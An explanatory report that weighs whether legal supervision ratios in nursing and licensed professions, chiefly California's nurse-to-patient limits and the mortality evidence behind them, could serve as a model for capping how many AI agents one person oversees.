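# Supervision ratios in healthcare and licensed professions as models for limits on AI agents per supervisor

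## What a supervision ratio is and which problem it answers

A supervision ratio is a legal limit on how many people, patients or cases one licensed person may be responsible for at once. California sets such limits for hospital nurses, some US states set them for physicians who oversee other clinicians, and Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, recognizes an anesthesiologist as directing at most four cases at a time. Rules for engineers instead require real control of the work and set no numerical limit. These rules are relevant to whether a law that requires a person to oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, should also limit how many agents that person oversees.

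The European Union has so far legislated only for the first half of that question. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems (those for hiring or credit scoring, for example) so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to monitor the system, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The article does not cap the number of systems per overseer. The only number of people it specifies is a minimum. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these duties begin in December 2027 for the first large group of systems, sixteen months later than the law first provided.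 They begin in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Some commentators want a numerical limit on agents per supervisor. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the management scholar Davenport (2026) thinks a person can oversee "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, but the essay doesn't support this figure with measurements.

### AI agents and how one person comes to run many

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions with software tools, with limited human input. A language model repeatedly picks a next step, calls a tool (to search, change a file or message a customer, for example) and reads the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) stresses that the model is only one part of an agent. The surrounding software and permissions also matter because they determine what the model's output can change in the world. A weak model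 with broad permissions can do more harm than a strong one that can only make suggestions.

It is easy to go from running one agent to running several, because an agent can work unattended while the person who started it starts another. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes an app developer's ordinary days with one agent fixing a bug, another building a feature, a third working on the website and a fourth helping with marketing. Groth copied and pasted information between them and tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code. In the summer of 2026, the coding tool Codex gained a function that lets one agent start others and send them messages. Groth now runs one orchestrator agent per project, which creates a separate thread for each piece of work and serves as the main point of contact, but does none of the building itself. The number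 of running agents can therefore rise without a new decision by the person in charge.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. This ratio does not show how many agents a given employee had open at once. The study also estimates that even non-technical staff would need half the work week to read everything their agents produce, which bears more directly on oversight. According to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news report on the same study, agents were waiting for a person during 80% of the elapsed time in sessions. Anthropic makes these agents and has rebuilt its work around them, so its figures are probably near the extreme of current practice.

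### Why a legislator would set a number

An agent that waits for a person causes only delay, but a person who clears the queue by approving requests without reading them can let harmful actions through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this problem, commonly called "approval fatigue", in which users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output, and a slow loss of the skills that checking requires. It also warns that the decline can go on for a long time before any particular failure gets through, so a regulator who waits for accidents would learn of the overload late.

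The first reason for a supervision ratio is that nurses, physicians and people who run software all have limited attention. Management theorists use the term span of control for the number of subordinates one manager can direct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the term to AI and says it is crucial to know how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. It notes that the number depends on the goal and the field. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says detailed supervision may be feasible for one agent but not for hundreds, and gives no figure in between. Even supervising one agent may be difficult, since *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that the speed and volume of a single agent's actions can strain the accountability of the person legally responsible for it. Limited attention is therefore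 a reason to set a limit, but it does not determine what the limit should be.

The case for a law is that employers save wages by giving each person more work, while someone else usually bears much of the resulting harm. In the 1990s, insurers were pressing American hospitals to cut costs, and nurses' pay was a large item in every hospital's budget. *Minimum Nurse Staffing Ratios in California Acute Care Hospitals* (Spetz, Seago and colleagues, 2000) reports that hospitals usually gave quality of care as the reason for changing their mix of staff, but the overriding reason was economic. One large system, Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, tried without success to cut registered nurses from more than 70% of its care staff to 55%, and in 1995 to 30%. When California's governor signed the country's first comprehensive hospital ratio law in 1999, he cited an "erosion in the quality of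 patient care", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Looking for That Magic Number of Nurses*. The same incentive exists with AI agents, perhaps in a stronger form. People deploy agents because they work without supervision, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that meaningful oversight can impose costs that undermine that advantage.

The third reason is that an outsider can count people more easily than judge how well someone is paying attention. Before California set fixed ratios, its regulations required each hospital, from 1996, to predict how much nursing its patients would need on each shift, using a "patient classification system", and to staff accordingly. In principle this is better than any fixed ratio because staffing adjusts to patients' needs. But the state gave little guidance on what made such a system valid, and Spetz and colleagues found widespread distrust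 of nearly all of them. Nursing unions alleged that hospitals built the formulas to fit their budgets and then often ignored the results. An inspector would have had to check the formula, its input data and the resulting staffing, whereas checking a fixed ratio takes only a list of patients and a list of nurses.

Hospital lobbyists replied that staffing decisions are "too complex to be made by formula", as California Healthline's *NURSE STAFFING* reported when the law passed. The evidence gave them some support. Spetz and colleagues, whose report was meant to help the state choose its ratios, concluded that neither the data nor the research literature indicated an ideal one. Some studies linked more registered nurses to fewer deaths and infections, but others found no relation. For an ordinary medical or surgical ward, the Service Employees International Union proposed a limit of four patients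 per nurse, the hospitals' association proposed ten, and the first version of the bill set six. Hospitals' reports to the state suggested that about 17% of them would have to add staff on these wards to meet the association's limit, and more than 80% to meet the union's. Spetz and colleagues also reported a concern, still raised about ratio laws, that hospitals staffed above the minimum would cut staff to that level.

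A supervision ratio is partly a negotiated compromise between cost and acceptable risk. Its main advantage over a more detailed standard is that an outsider can check whether it is being met, even when nobody can show that a limit of six is better than a limit of five.

### Three kinds of rule

Rules on supervision and workload fall into three kinds, which differ in what they limit.

A workload ratio limits how much direct work one person carries, such as how many patients a nurse personally cares for. Since June 1, 2026, freestanding psychiatric hospitals in California have needed a minimum of one licensed nurse per six adults, or per five patients if they are under eighteen, according to the California Department of Public Health's *AFL 26-17* (2026), a letter to the hospitals.

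A span-of-supervision cap limits how many workers one person oversees. The standard example is the cap on physician assistants (PAs). PAs are licensed clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, and most US states require them to have some legal relationship with a physician. In a state with a cap of four, a physician who already supervises four PAs may not take on a fifth, even if each PA sees few patients.

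The third kind is a duty to exercise real control, with no fixed limit on the number of people supervised. An engineer who puts a professional seal on a set of building plans must have been in responsible charge of them, which means direct control and personal supervision of the work, whether two people drafted the plans or twenty. If the building fails or someone complains, a licensing board asks whether the engineer actually controlled the work.

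Most of the good evidence on ratios concerns the first kind, especially for nurses, and applies to supervision only by analogy. A nurse with one patient too many has less time to give each patient medicine, notice a fever or call a doctor, and the harm follows directly from work left undone. A supervisor's heavier load causes harm only when a worker makes a mistake and the supervisor misses it. Suppose a worker makes 20 errors in every 1,000 tasks. If a heavier load means that the supervisor catches a quarter of them instead of half, the number missed rises from 10 to 15. For a better worker who makes one error in every 1,000 tasks, the same change raises the number missed from 0.5 to 0.75. Both are increases of 50%, but the second adds one-twentieth as many errors, so a cap that makes sense for the first worker may be unnecessarily strict for the second. Studies of how deaths vary with the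 number of patients per nurse measure neither a worker's error rate nor the share of errors a supervisor catches.

Supervising software also differs from supervising people. Software developers in the studies behind *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for monitoring several coding agents at once, described their work in terms of managing people. But the paper cautions that supervision between people also rests on relationships, mutual accountability and professional development. An agent has no license to lose, as a PA does, so its supervisor has to rely more on checking its work.

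### The working parts of a ratio

Two laws with the same number can differ greatly in effect, because the number is one of six parts.

- The counting unit is the thing the ratio counts: patients, beds, workers, full-time equivalents, signed agreements or cases.
- The number is the limit itself, which may vary by setting or by the age of the patient.
- Required tasks are what the responsible person must do personally. Medicare's limit of four cases for an anesthesiologist comes with a list of them.
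- Presence is how near the supervisor must be, from reachable by telephone to standing in the room.
- Adjustment for experience loosens the rule as the supervised person gains skill, as with doctors in training. A workload ratio may adjust instead for acuity, which is how ill a patient is and so how much care the patient needs.
- Enforcement covers who checks, how often, and what a violation costs.

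California's psychiatric rule has several of these parts. It counts psychiatric technicians and vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, as "licensed nurses", but limits them to half of the licensed nurses on a unit. This definition provoked as much argument as the ratio itself. According to Working Nurse's *Nursing & Healthcare News*, the union National Nurses United called the result "an inferior standard", while the California Hospital Association predicted that hospitals would close beds rather than risk fines. One to six is the minimum, and hospitals must consider acuity, the skills of the staff and the time that assessments take when deciding how far to exceed it. A separate state law raises the penalties and makes each day out of ratio a separate violation, as the lawyers Watkins and Stone (2026) explain in *California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing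 Ratios for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals*, so a hospital that runs short for a month faces about thirty violations where it might have faced one.

The choice of counting unit can mislead even people who study staffing. In 1999 the Los Angeles Times reported that California had the second-lowest number of nurses per patient in the nation. A year later Spetz and colleagues measured registered nurses' hours per patient day, adjusted for outpatients, and found that the state was above the national average.

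### Odds ratios and difference-in-differences

Research on ratios often reports its results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. If 20 of every 1,000 surgical patients die in hospitals with light nurse workloads, the odds of death are 20 to 980, or about 0.0204. If the odds ratio for heavier workloads is 1.07, the odds there are 7% higher, about 0.0218, or a little over 21 deaths per 1,000. When a study gives the odds ratio per additional patient, the ratio is multiplied by itself for each extra patient, so two more patients per nurse go with odds about 14% higher (1.07 × 1.07).

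For rare outcomes such as these deaths, odds and risk are nearly equal, but for common outcomes they differ. If half of all nurses leave some task undone on a shift, an odds ratio of 1.5 means the share rises from 50% to 60%, an increase of a fifth rather than a half.

An odds ratio from a comparison of hospitals also leaves the cause uncertain. Hospitals with more nurses may have better equipment or healthier patients, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure. When a law changes, researchers can use a firmer test called difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that got the rule with the change in places that did not. Suppose nursing hours per patient per day rise from 6.0 to 6.9 in a state with a new ratio, and from 5.8 to 6.2 in states without one. The estimated effect of the rule is the first increase minus the second, or 0.9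 − 0.4 = 0.5 hours.

The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can check directly. It also depends on the starting date. California passed its hospital law in 1999, and California Healthline reported that it would take effect no earlier than 2002, so hospitals had years to hire ahead of it. A study that compares later staffing with the last year before the law took effect would include those early hires in its baseline and underestimate the law's effect.

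## How harm rises with the number of patients per nurse

### From a heavier load to a death

A nurse's workload can lead to a patient's death through a series of omissions that may each seem minor at the time. Nurses stay on a hospital ward between doctors' visits, so a nurse is usually the first person who could notice that a patient is getting worse. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) calls registered nurses "an around-the-clock surveillance system".

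Suppose a patient's bowel begins to leak two days after surgery, and over several hours the pulse climbs and the blood pressure falls. On a 12-hour shift, a nurse with four patients has three hours for each, and a nurse with eight has an hour and a half. If medicines and dressings, which can't wait, take 75 minutes per patient, doubling the number of patients cuts the time left to watch each one by six-sevenths, from 105 minutes to 15. The busier nurse skips a round of measurements, which is called missed care. As a result, staff find the leak at six in the morning instead of two, which delays surgery by four hours. By then the infection has spread too far to treat, and the patient's death is classed as a failure to rescue.

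Researchers have studied the link from workload to missed care the most. At the *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*, Walter Sermeus presented a survey of more than 33,000 nurses in 12 countries, in which one in four had lacked the time to watch patients properly. The systematic review *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care* (2018) found that in almost all studies, nurses on thinly staffed wards reported more missed care. They dropped planning and communication more often than clinical tasks, but missed monitoring was still common. Every study in the review relied on subjective measures, mostly nurses' recollections.

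Some harder evidence links staffing to late detection. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) cites a British study of how often staff failed to respond when the most acutely ill patients deteriorated. That rate depended on the number of registered nurses but not on the number of support workers.

Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the harm from low staffing is due to missed care. They measure the link between staffing and an outcome, then add missed care to the model and see how much the link shrinks. If an odds ratio of 1.07 per patient fell to 1.03, missed care would account for a little over half of the effect (on the logarithmic scale these models use). In *Rationing of Nursing Care and Its Relationship with Nurse Staffing*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2019) applied a related method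 to surveys of 7,802 nurses and 5,430 patients. Nurses on units with fewer nurses per patient reported withholding more care, and a model in which withheld care connects staffing to patients' outcomes was statistically significant. But the study is weak evidence about deaths, because only living patients could answer the survey. *In‐hospital mortality as the side effect of missed care* (2020) examines deaths and concludes that low staffing causes them, but it covers only one Polish hospital.

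Self-reports can distort estimates of how much of the link between patients per nurse and deaths is explained by missed care. An exhausted nurse may overestimate both the number of patients and the care missed, which raises the estimate. Care that was missed without anyone noticing lowers it. Missed care is still a well-supported explanation of the deaths, but its exact share of them remains uncertain.

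### The comparisons between hospitals

Aiken and colleagues published their study while California was choosing its ratios, and it became the standard reference for the claim that heavier nurse workloads increase patient deaths. In 1999 they surveyed 10,184 nurses at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals, asked how many patients each had cared for on the last shift, and averaged the answers for each hospital. They matched these averages to the records of 232,342 general, orthopedic and vascular surgery patients, 2.0% of whom died within 30 days of admission. After adjusting for the patients' illnesses and each hospital's size, teaching role and technology, they found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death (95% confidence interval 3% to 12%).

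The odds of failure to rescue, meaning death among patients with complications, also rose by 7% for each additional patient per nurse. About 23% of the patients had a major complication, and 8.4% of those patients died. The researchers assumed that everyone who died had had a complication, so the overall death rate and the failure-to-rescue rate count the same 4,535 deaths. If heavy workloads raised the overall death rate mainly by causing more complications, the death rate among patients with complications would hardly change. It rose about as steeply as the overall rate, which suggests that the harm arises mostly after a complication has occurred.

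Overload can also perpetuate itself. Aiken and colleagues found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 23% higher odds of burnout and 15% higher odds of job dissatisfaction. Among nurses who were both burned out and dissatisfied, 43% intended to leave within a year, compared with 11% of those who were neither. Each departure leaves the remaining nurses with more patients, at least until the hospital finds a replacement.

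Twelve years later, the same research group found almost the same figure in Europe. *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) combined a survey of 26,516 nurses in 300 hospitals with the records of 422,730 surgical patients aged 50 or older. Hospital averages ranged from 3.4 patients per nurse in Norway to 17.9 in Spain. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 6.8% higher odds of death, and each 10-point rise in the percentage of nurses with a bachelor's degree was associated with 7% lower odds.

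The European result depends more on statistical adjustment than this agreement suggests. In Pennsylvania, the unadjusted odds ratio was 1.14, and it fell to 1.07 as the researchers accounted for differences between patients and hospitals. In Europe, the odds ratio was 1.005, or almost no effect, when the model adjusted only for differences between countries. It rose to 1.068 after the researchers added patient and hospital characteristics and the nurses' education. This could happen if better-staffed hospitals treat sicker patients, because the extra illness would hide the benefit of the extra nurses. But the finding is only as reliable as the adjustment, which used routine hospital records that the researchers couldn't check.

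### Deaths per 1,000 patients at four, six and eight patients per nurse

Converting an odds ratio into a number of deaths requires a baseline. Aiken and colleagues estimated that possibly 4,000 of their 232,342 patients would have died if every hospital had had four patients per nurse, or about 17 in every 1,000. The odds of death at that staffing level are 17 to 983, or 0.0173. Each additional patient per nurse multiplies the odds by 1.07, so at six patients per nurse they are 0.0173 × 1.07 × 1.07 = 0.0198. The risk is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which is 0.0198 ÷ 1.0198, or 19.4 deaths per 1,000. The last column of the table shows how many nurses a hospital with 120 patients would need on each shift.

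| Patients per nurse | Odds of death | Deaths per 1,000 patients | Nurses per shift for 120 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0173 | 17.0 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.0185 | 18.2 | 24 |
| 6 | 0.0198 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 20.7 | about 17 |
| 8 | 0.0227 | 22.2 | 15 |

Moving from four patients per nurse to eight therefore adds about five deaths per 1,000 surgical patients. The study's estimates are slightly lower because the researchers calculated the change for each patient separately and added up the results. They estimated 2.3 additional deaths per 1,000 when moving from four to six patients per nurse, 2.6 from six to eight, and 5.0 from four to eight (confidence interval 2.4 to 7.6). Among patients with complications, the increase from four to eight was 18.2 deaths per 1,000.

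The same odds ratio adds fewer deaths where fewer patients die to begin with. In the nine European countries, 13 of every 1,000 surgical patients died. If that were the rate at four patients per nurse, doubling the load to eight would raise it to 17, an increase of four deaths instead of five.

### Whether the workload causes the deaths

Comparisons between hospitals may overstate how many lives nurses save, because better-staffed hospitals may also have better equipment and more doctors. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, warn that studies of a single staff group might overestimate its effect for this reason. Blair-Stahn, Woodward and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between staffing and adverse events in Washington State hospitals*, found more falls, pressure sores and medication errors in general hospitals where there were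 more patients per member of the whole care team. The share of registered nurses within the team had a smaller and less certain effect.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing a hospital unit with itself at different times, because the building, the equipment and the usual mix of patients stay roughly the same while staffing varies. *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues, 2011) did this for 197,961 admissions and 176,696 eight-hour shifts in 43 units of one large American hospital. The hospital used a patient classification system to set a target for nursing hours on each shift. Many people in California distrusted this kind of system, but the researchers describe this one as well calibrated and audited. They flagged about 16% of shifts because staffing fell at least eight hours below target, which is equivalent to one nurse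 missing for the whole shift.

Each below-target shift during a patient's stay raised the hazard of death by 2% (a hazard ratio of 1.02). The hazard is the rate at which patients who are still alive die at a given point in their stay. The increase was 3% per shift when the researchers counted only shifts in the first five days, and 5% when they counted only shifts in the previous two days. The hospital was well staffed and had only 61% of the deaths expected for such patients, so generally poor care can't explain these effects. But the data come from one unusually good hospital, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

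Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, used a similar approach on a larger scale. They linked the daily staffing of 185 adult units in four English hospital groups to the records of 626,313 patients between 2015 and 2020. A day counted as understaffed when nursing hours per patient fell below the ward's average. Each day of registered-nurse understaffing during the first five days of a stay raised the hazard of death by 7.9% (confidence interval 7.0% to 8.9%). In this model the effect compounds, so a patient whose first three days were all understaffed faces a hazard about 26% higher. The estimate did not change when they adjusted for the season and for weekends, when hospitals have fewer other staff.

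Acuity is harder to account for, because managers respond to it. When a ward's patients are sicker than usual, managers try harder to fill every shift, but more patients die anyway. Zaranko and colleagues point out that this would make good staffing look less useful than it is, so they may have underestimated its benefit. A similar response may explain why, among the most acutely ill patients in Saville and colleagues' data, those who went short of support workers were less likely to die. The shortage is unlikely to have saved anyone. It is more likely that wards called in extra support workers for patients who were already in the most danger.

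Acuity can also bias a study in the other direction. In *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, Juvé-Udina, Adamuz and colleagues (2025) studied 183,085 patients in eight public hospitals in Catalonia. They estimated how many hours of nursing each patient needed and divided the hours available by that figure, instead of counting patients per nurse. Patients needed an average of 4.5 hours a day, and their wards had 2.6 hours available per patient. Patients whose wards covered more than 90% of their needs had a 59% lower risk of dying in the hospital than the other patients.

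That is far larger than any effect in the other studies, and most of it probably reflects how ill the patients were. The available hours hardly varied with need. The least ill group needed 2.7 hours and had 2.5, while one of the sickest groups needed 7.9 and had 2.4. Coverage was therefore about 90% for the first group and 30% for the second, but the sicker patients would have died more often at any staffing level. The researchers adjusted for age, the reason for admission and the type of ward, but not for patients' other illnesses. The study is therefore better evidence of how poorly uniform staffing can match patients' needs than of how many lives better coverage would save.

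Strikes change nursing care for reasons largely unrelated to how ill the patients are. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) found that nurses' strikes in New York State raised in-hospital deaths by 18.3% and 30-day readmissions by 5.7% among patients admitted during a strike. An earlier version of the paper, which uses data on strikes from 1984 to 2004, gives slightly higher figures and reports little change in patients' characteristics or severity of illness. This is good evidence that nursing affects survival, but it can't show the effect of one more patient per nurse, because a strike also removes the people who know the ward and disrupts the rest of the hospital. Staffing laws in California and in Queensland, Australia, offer a closer test because they change the ratio itself.

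Together, the comparisons within wards and the evidence from strikes make it likely that low staffing causes some deaths. The size of the effect is less certain. Saville and colleagues calculate that hospitals could have avoided 6,527 of the 31,885 deaths in their data, about one in five, by raising staffing on every understaffed day to the ward's average, but this assumes that the whole statistical link is causal.

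### Permanent, temporary and support staff

Counting every nurse equally in a ratio assumes that nurses are interchangeable. Zaranko and colleagues tested this assumption with the 2017 rosters of 53 wards in three London hospitals, which recorded each worker's pay grade and type of contract. They compared each ward's better-staffed days with its worse-staffed days. The average ward had about 12 registered nurses and 4 support workers over 24 hours, all on 12-hour shifts. Deaths had no clear link with the share of planned hours filled by all staff combined. But one more 12-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with 9.6% lower odds that a patient died on the ward that day, although the confidence interval ran from 0.3% to 18%. Additional support workers made no detectable difference.

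An additional hour from the most senior ward nurses had 2.2 times the effect of an additional hour from nurses in the lowest registered grade.

English hospitals fill gaps in nurse staffing with "bank" staff, who are mostly the hospital's own employees working extra shifts, and with agency staff from outside companies. Zaranko and colleagues found that one more percentage point of planned nursing hours lowered the odds of a death by about 1.2% when permanent nurses worked them and by 1.4% when bank nurses did. The estimate for agency nurses was 0.9%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that agency nurses are not effective substitutes, but the three estimates are close and their confidence intervals overlap, so these data alone don't establish a difference.

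Saville and colleagues report clearer results from the larger English dataset. They found that agency staff save lives compared with leaving a shift unfilled, but 62% fewer than permanent staff would. An agency nurse may be just as skilled but not know where the ward keeps its equipment, which doctor to call, or how a patient looked the day before.

This difference affects the cost of meeting a staffing standard. Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. With permanent staff, eliminating understaffing would cost £2,778 per QALY, well below the £10,000 that England's health-technology agency regards as exceptional value. Counting shorter hospital stays, it would even save money, but only on the especially strong assumption that understaffing caused the whole difference in length of stay. With agency staff, the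 cost rises to between £7,320 and £14,639 per QALY, depending on what agencies charge, and the number of lives saved falls from 6,527 to 2,477, so a hospital that routinely uses agency staff to meet a legal ratio forgoes much of the benefit.

### A slope or a threshold

If harm stayed low up to some number of patients per nurse and then rose sharply, legislators could set the limit just below that number, but the data contain no such point if harm rises steadily.

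In Pennsylvania, Aiken and colleagues found that additional nurses had about the same effect on the odds of death at every staffing level in the sample, which ran from roughly four to eight patients per nurse. California's hospital association had proposed ten patients per nurse, but too few hospitals in the sample had that ratio to estimate its effect on deaths. The researchers thought California was wise to reject ten in favor of five or six, but said their results did not show whether there was a ratio that hospitals should not exceed.

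Zaranko and colleagues report a possible threshold, though a steady rise in risk would fit their figures about as well. When a ward was at least 12 hours short of its planned registered-nurse hours, the odds of a death were 9% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The odds were 23% higher at 16 hours short and 37% higher at 24. The researchers suggest that a team can absorb the loss of one nurse but not of two, which is plausible, since colleagues can share one absent nurse's patients. But the estimates rise at every step from 4 hours to 24, the confidence intervals at 12 and 16 hours overlap heavily, and wards were 24 hours short on only 3% of days.

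The Catalan study found the fewest deaths where available hours were between 75% and 125% of need, which suggests that the benefit levels off. But its problem with acuity applies here too, and the researchers chose their 90% standard from the same curves they then used to test it. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues, 2018), an earlier English study, found signs that deaths rose when wards had too few or too many assistants, but found no point at which more registered nurses stopped helping. Saville and colleagues likewise found larger effects when they set their definition of registered-nurse understaffing above the ward's average, so average staffing did not seem to be enough. For registered nurses, the evidence favors the view that more staffing keeps reducing harm, at least over the range that ordinary hospitals use.

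Some limits are more sensible than others because each stricter step requires more additional nurses than the last. In the table above, going from eight patients per nurse to seven prevents 1.4 deaths per 1,000 patients and takes about two more nurses per shift. Going from five to four takes six more nurses, almost three times as many, and prevents slightly fewer deaths, 1.2 per 1,000 patients. The choice of limit therefore depends on what nurses cost, how many are available and how much a society will pay to prevent a death. Research still does not indicate an ideal ratio, even though the evidence of harm is much better than it was when California chose its limits.

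The studies that best establish causation don't translate into a fixed number of patients per nurse. Saville and colleagues compared each ward's staffing with its own average, and Needleman and colleagues compared each shift's staffing with a target based on its patients' needs. Both show that it is dangerous for staffing to fall below a unit's usual or required level. The studies that do count patients per nurse compare different hospitals, which makes the cause least certain.

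Even a well-chosen limit on patients per nurse can leave out part of the workload. Needleman and colleagues found that a shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges raised the hazard of death by 4%, twice the effect of a shift that was short by one nurse. A nurse who discharges two of five patients and then admits two new ones never exceeds a limit of five, but has cared for seven people. The time of day may matter too. Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues studied 77,289 admissions to 82 Japanese wards in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (2026). They linked understaffing on the day shift to more deaths, but found no such link for evenings and nights. If that holds elsewhere, applying the same limit at all hours would require some nurses at times when they prevent fewer deaths.

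## California's fixed nurse ratios: rule, hospital responses and enforcement

### The statute and the numbers

Assembly Bill 394 (AB 394), which California passed in 1999, left it to the state's health department to set a minimum number of licensed nurses per patient for each type of hospital unit. According to Watkins and Stone, the law also bars hospitals from having unlicensed staff do nursing work in place of a registered nurse, and requires them to add nurses above the minimum when their patient classification systems show that patients need more care. The law therefore kept the classification systems that unions distrusted, but added a fixed minimum.

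The first ratios took effect in January 2004. *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals* (2009), written by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for the California HealthCare Foundation, describes the dispute that followed. The limit on medical and surgical wards started at six patients per nurse and was due to fall to five in January 2005. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration suspended the change in November 2004, but a court overturned the suspension in March 2005. The limit of five took full effect that April, after the hospitals' association lost its own court challenges.

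*Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) uses a 2006 survey of 22,336 hospital nurses to compare California with New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which had no such limits. The table shows California's limits in 2006, the average number of patients nurses had on their last shift, and the share of nurses who were within California's limit.

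| Unit | California's limit | Average patients per nurse (CA / NJ / PA) | Nurses within the limit (CA / NJ / PA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and surgical | 5 | 4.8 / 6.8 / 6.5 | 88% / 19% / 33% |
| Pediatric | 4 | 3.6 / 4.6 / 4.4 | 85% / 52% / 66% |
| Intensive care | 2 | 2.1 / 2.5 / 2.3 | 85% / 63% / 71% |
| Telemetry (heart monitoring) | 5 | 4.5 / 5.9 / 5.7 | 93% / 35% / 52% |
| Oncology | 5 | 4.6 / 6.3 / 5.7 | 90% / 29% / 55% |
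| Psychiatric | 6 | 5.7 / 7.0 / 7.9 | 81% / 56% / 42% |
| Labor and delivery | 3 | 2.4 / 2.6 / 2.8 | 94% / 88% / 89% |

Some of these limits were close to what hospitals already did. In New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which had no such law, almost nine in ten labor and delivery nurses were within California's limit. On medical and surgical wards, only one in five nurses in New Jersey and one in three in Pennsylvania were within it.

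Up to half of the nurses a hospital counts toward the ratio may be licensed vocational nurses. Hospitals use few of them, because vocational nurses may not assess patients or give intravenous medicines. A registered nurse must do those tasks for them, and some managers told the UCSF researchers that their registered nurses thought this added to their workload. If a registered nurse and a vocational nurse have five patients each, they comply with a limit of five, but the registered nurse is partly responsible for all ten.

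### Compliance at all times

Hospitals must meet the ratios at all times, including when nurses are at lunch. Suppose a ward has 30 patients and six nurses, the legal minimum. When one nurse leaves for a meal, the other five have six patients each, and the ward is breaking the law. California's labor code entitles the nurses to meal breaks, so the hospital can't cancel them. It needs a seventh nurse for at least the three hours that six half-hour meals take.

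UCSF researchers interviewed 23 managers at 12 hospitals about the ratios, and most raised the problem of covering nurses' meal breaks. Many hospitals created float pools, groups of nurses who move between units to fill gaps. These nurses need training in several specialties, since a nurse who covers lunch in a cardiac unit has to be able to care for cardiac patients. Other hospitals used charge nurses, who run a unit during a shift, or temporary nurses from agencies. One hospital created a short shift just to cover meals.

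Nurses got more reliable breaks. In the 2006 survey, 74% of California's nurses said a 30-minute break was part of their typical day, compared with 51% in New Jersey and 45% in Pennsylvania. But managers thought nurses resented losing the freedom to decide when to take a break, and some worried about patients passing to a different nurse mid-shift.

Most of the managers wanted the state to drop the words "at all times". They said the rule was expensive to follow on days when several nurses called in sick. They also thought the ratios were too strict at night and for patients waiting to go home, and too lenient for patients with several chronic illnesses. These are employers' views, and only 12 of the 20 hospitals the researchers approached took part.

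### Hiring, aides and finances

A California HealthCare Foundation study of 410 hospitals found that registered nurses' hours per patient day were 14% to 19% higher after the ratios took effect in 2004 than before, in every type of hospital that it examined. Hours had been rising since 1999 and rose faster after 2002. New hires peaked in 2002, at 29% of hospital employees, and for-profit hospitals, which started with fewer nurses than average, did most of their hiring a year earlier. Hospitals therefore began to prepare well before the deadline. The study has no comparison states, so it can't show how much of the increase was due to the law.

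For-profit hospitals, hospitals run by local health districts and those with many low-income patients all started with fewer nursing hours per patient day than the state average, and their hours grew more slowly than elsewhere. A fixed minimum should narrow this gap if every hospital complies, because the hospitals furthest below it have the most nurses to add. Hours per patient day are only a rough guide to compliance, though, because they combine units with different limits.

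Before the law, some critics expected hospitals to meet the ratios with cheaper vocational nurses. In the 2006 survey, 15% of California's nurses reported greater use of vocational nurses since the law and 25% reported less. Nine of the 12 hospitals in the UCSF interviews said registered nurses made up at least 90% of their nursing staff. Limits on what vocational nurses may do probably protected the mix of skills more than the 50% rule did.

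Hospitals saved money on staff whom the ratios don't count. A third of the nurses in the survey reported less use of unlicensed aides, and 27% reported less support from workers such as cleaners and unit clerks. Managers at several of the 12 hospitals described the same change and said that registered nurses were unhappy about having to bathe patients. But statewide records show that aide hours per patient stayed fairly stable from 1999 to 2006. Cuts at some hospitals may have offset growth at others, or nurses may have noticed losses more than gains. Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the loss of aides increased nurses' workloads overall. In California, 73% of nurses called their workload reasonable, compared with about 60% in the other two states.

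The ratios could also delay care for patients who had not yet reached a ward. Some managers said that emergency departments held patients longer because no ward had a nurse free to take them, and that in rare cases ambulances went to other hospitals. A patient waiting in the emergency department does not count toward a ward's ratio, so the ward can comply by not admitting them. The interviews don't show how often this happened.

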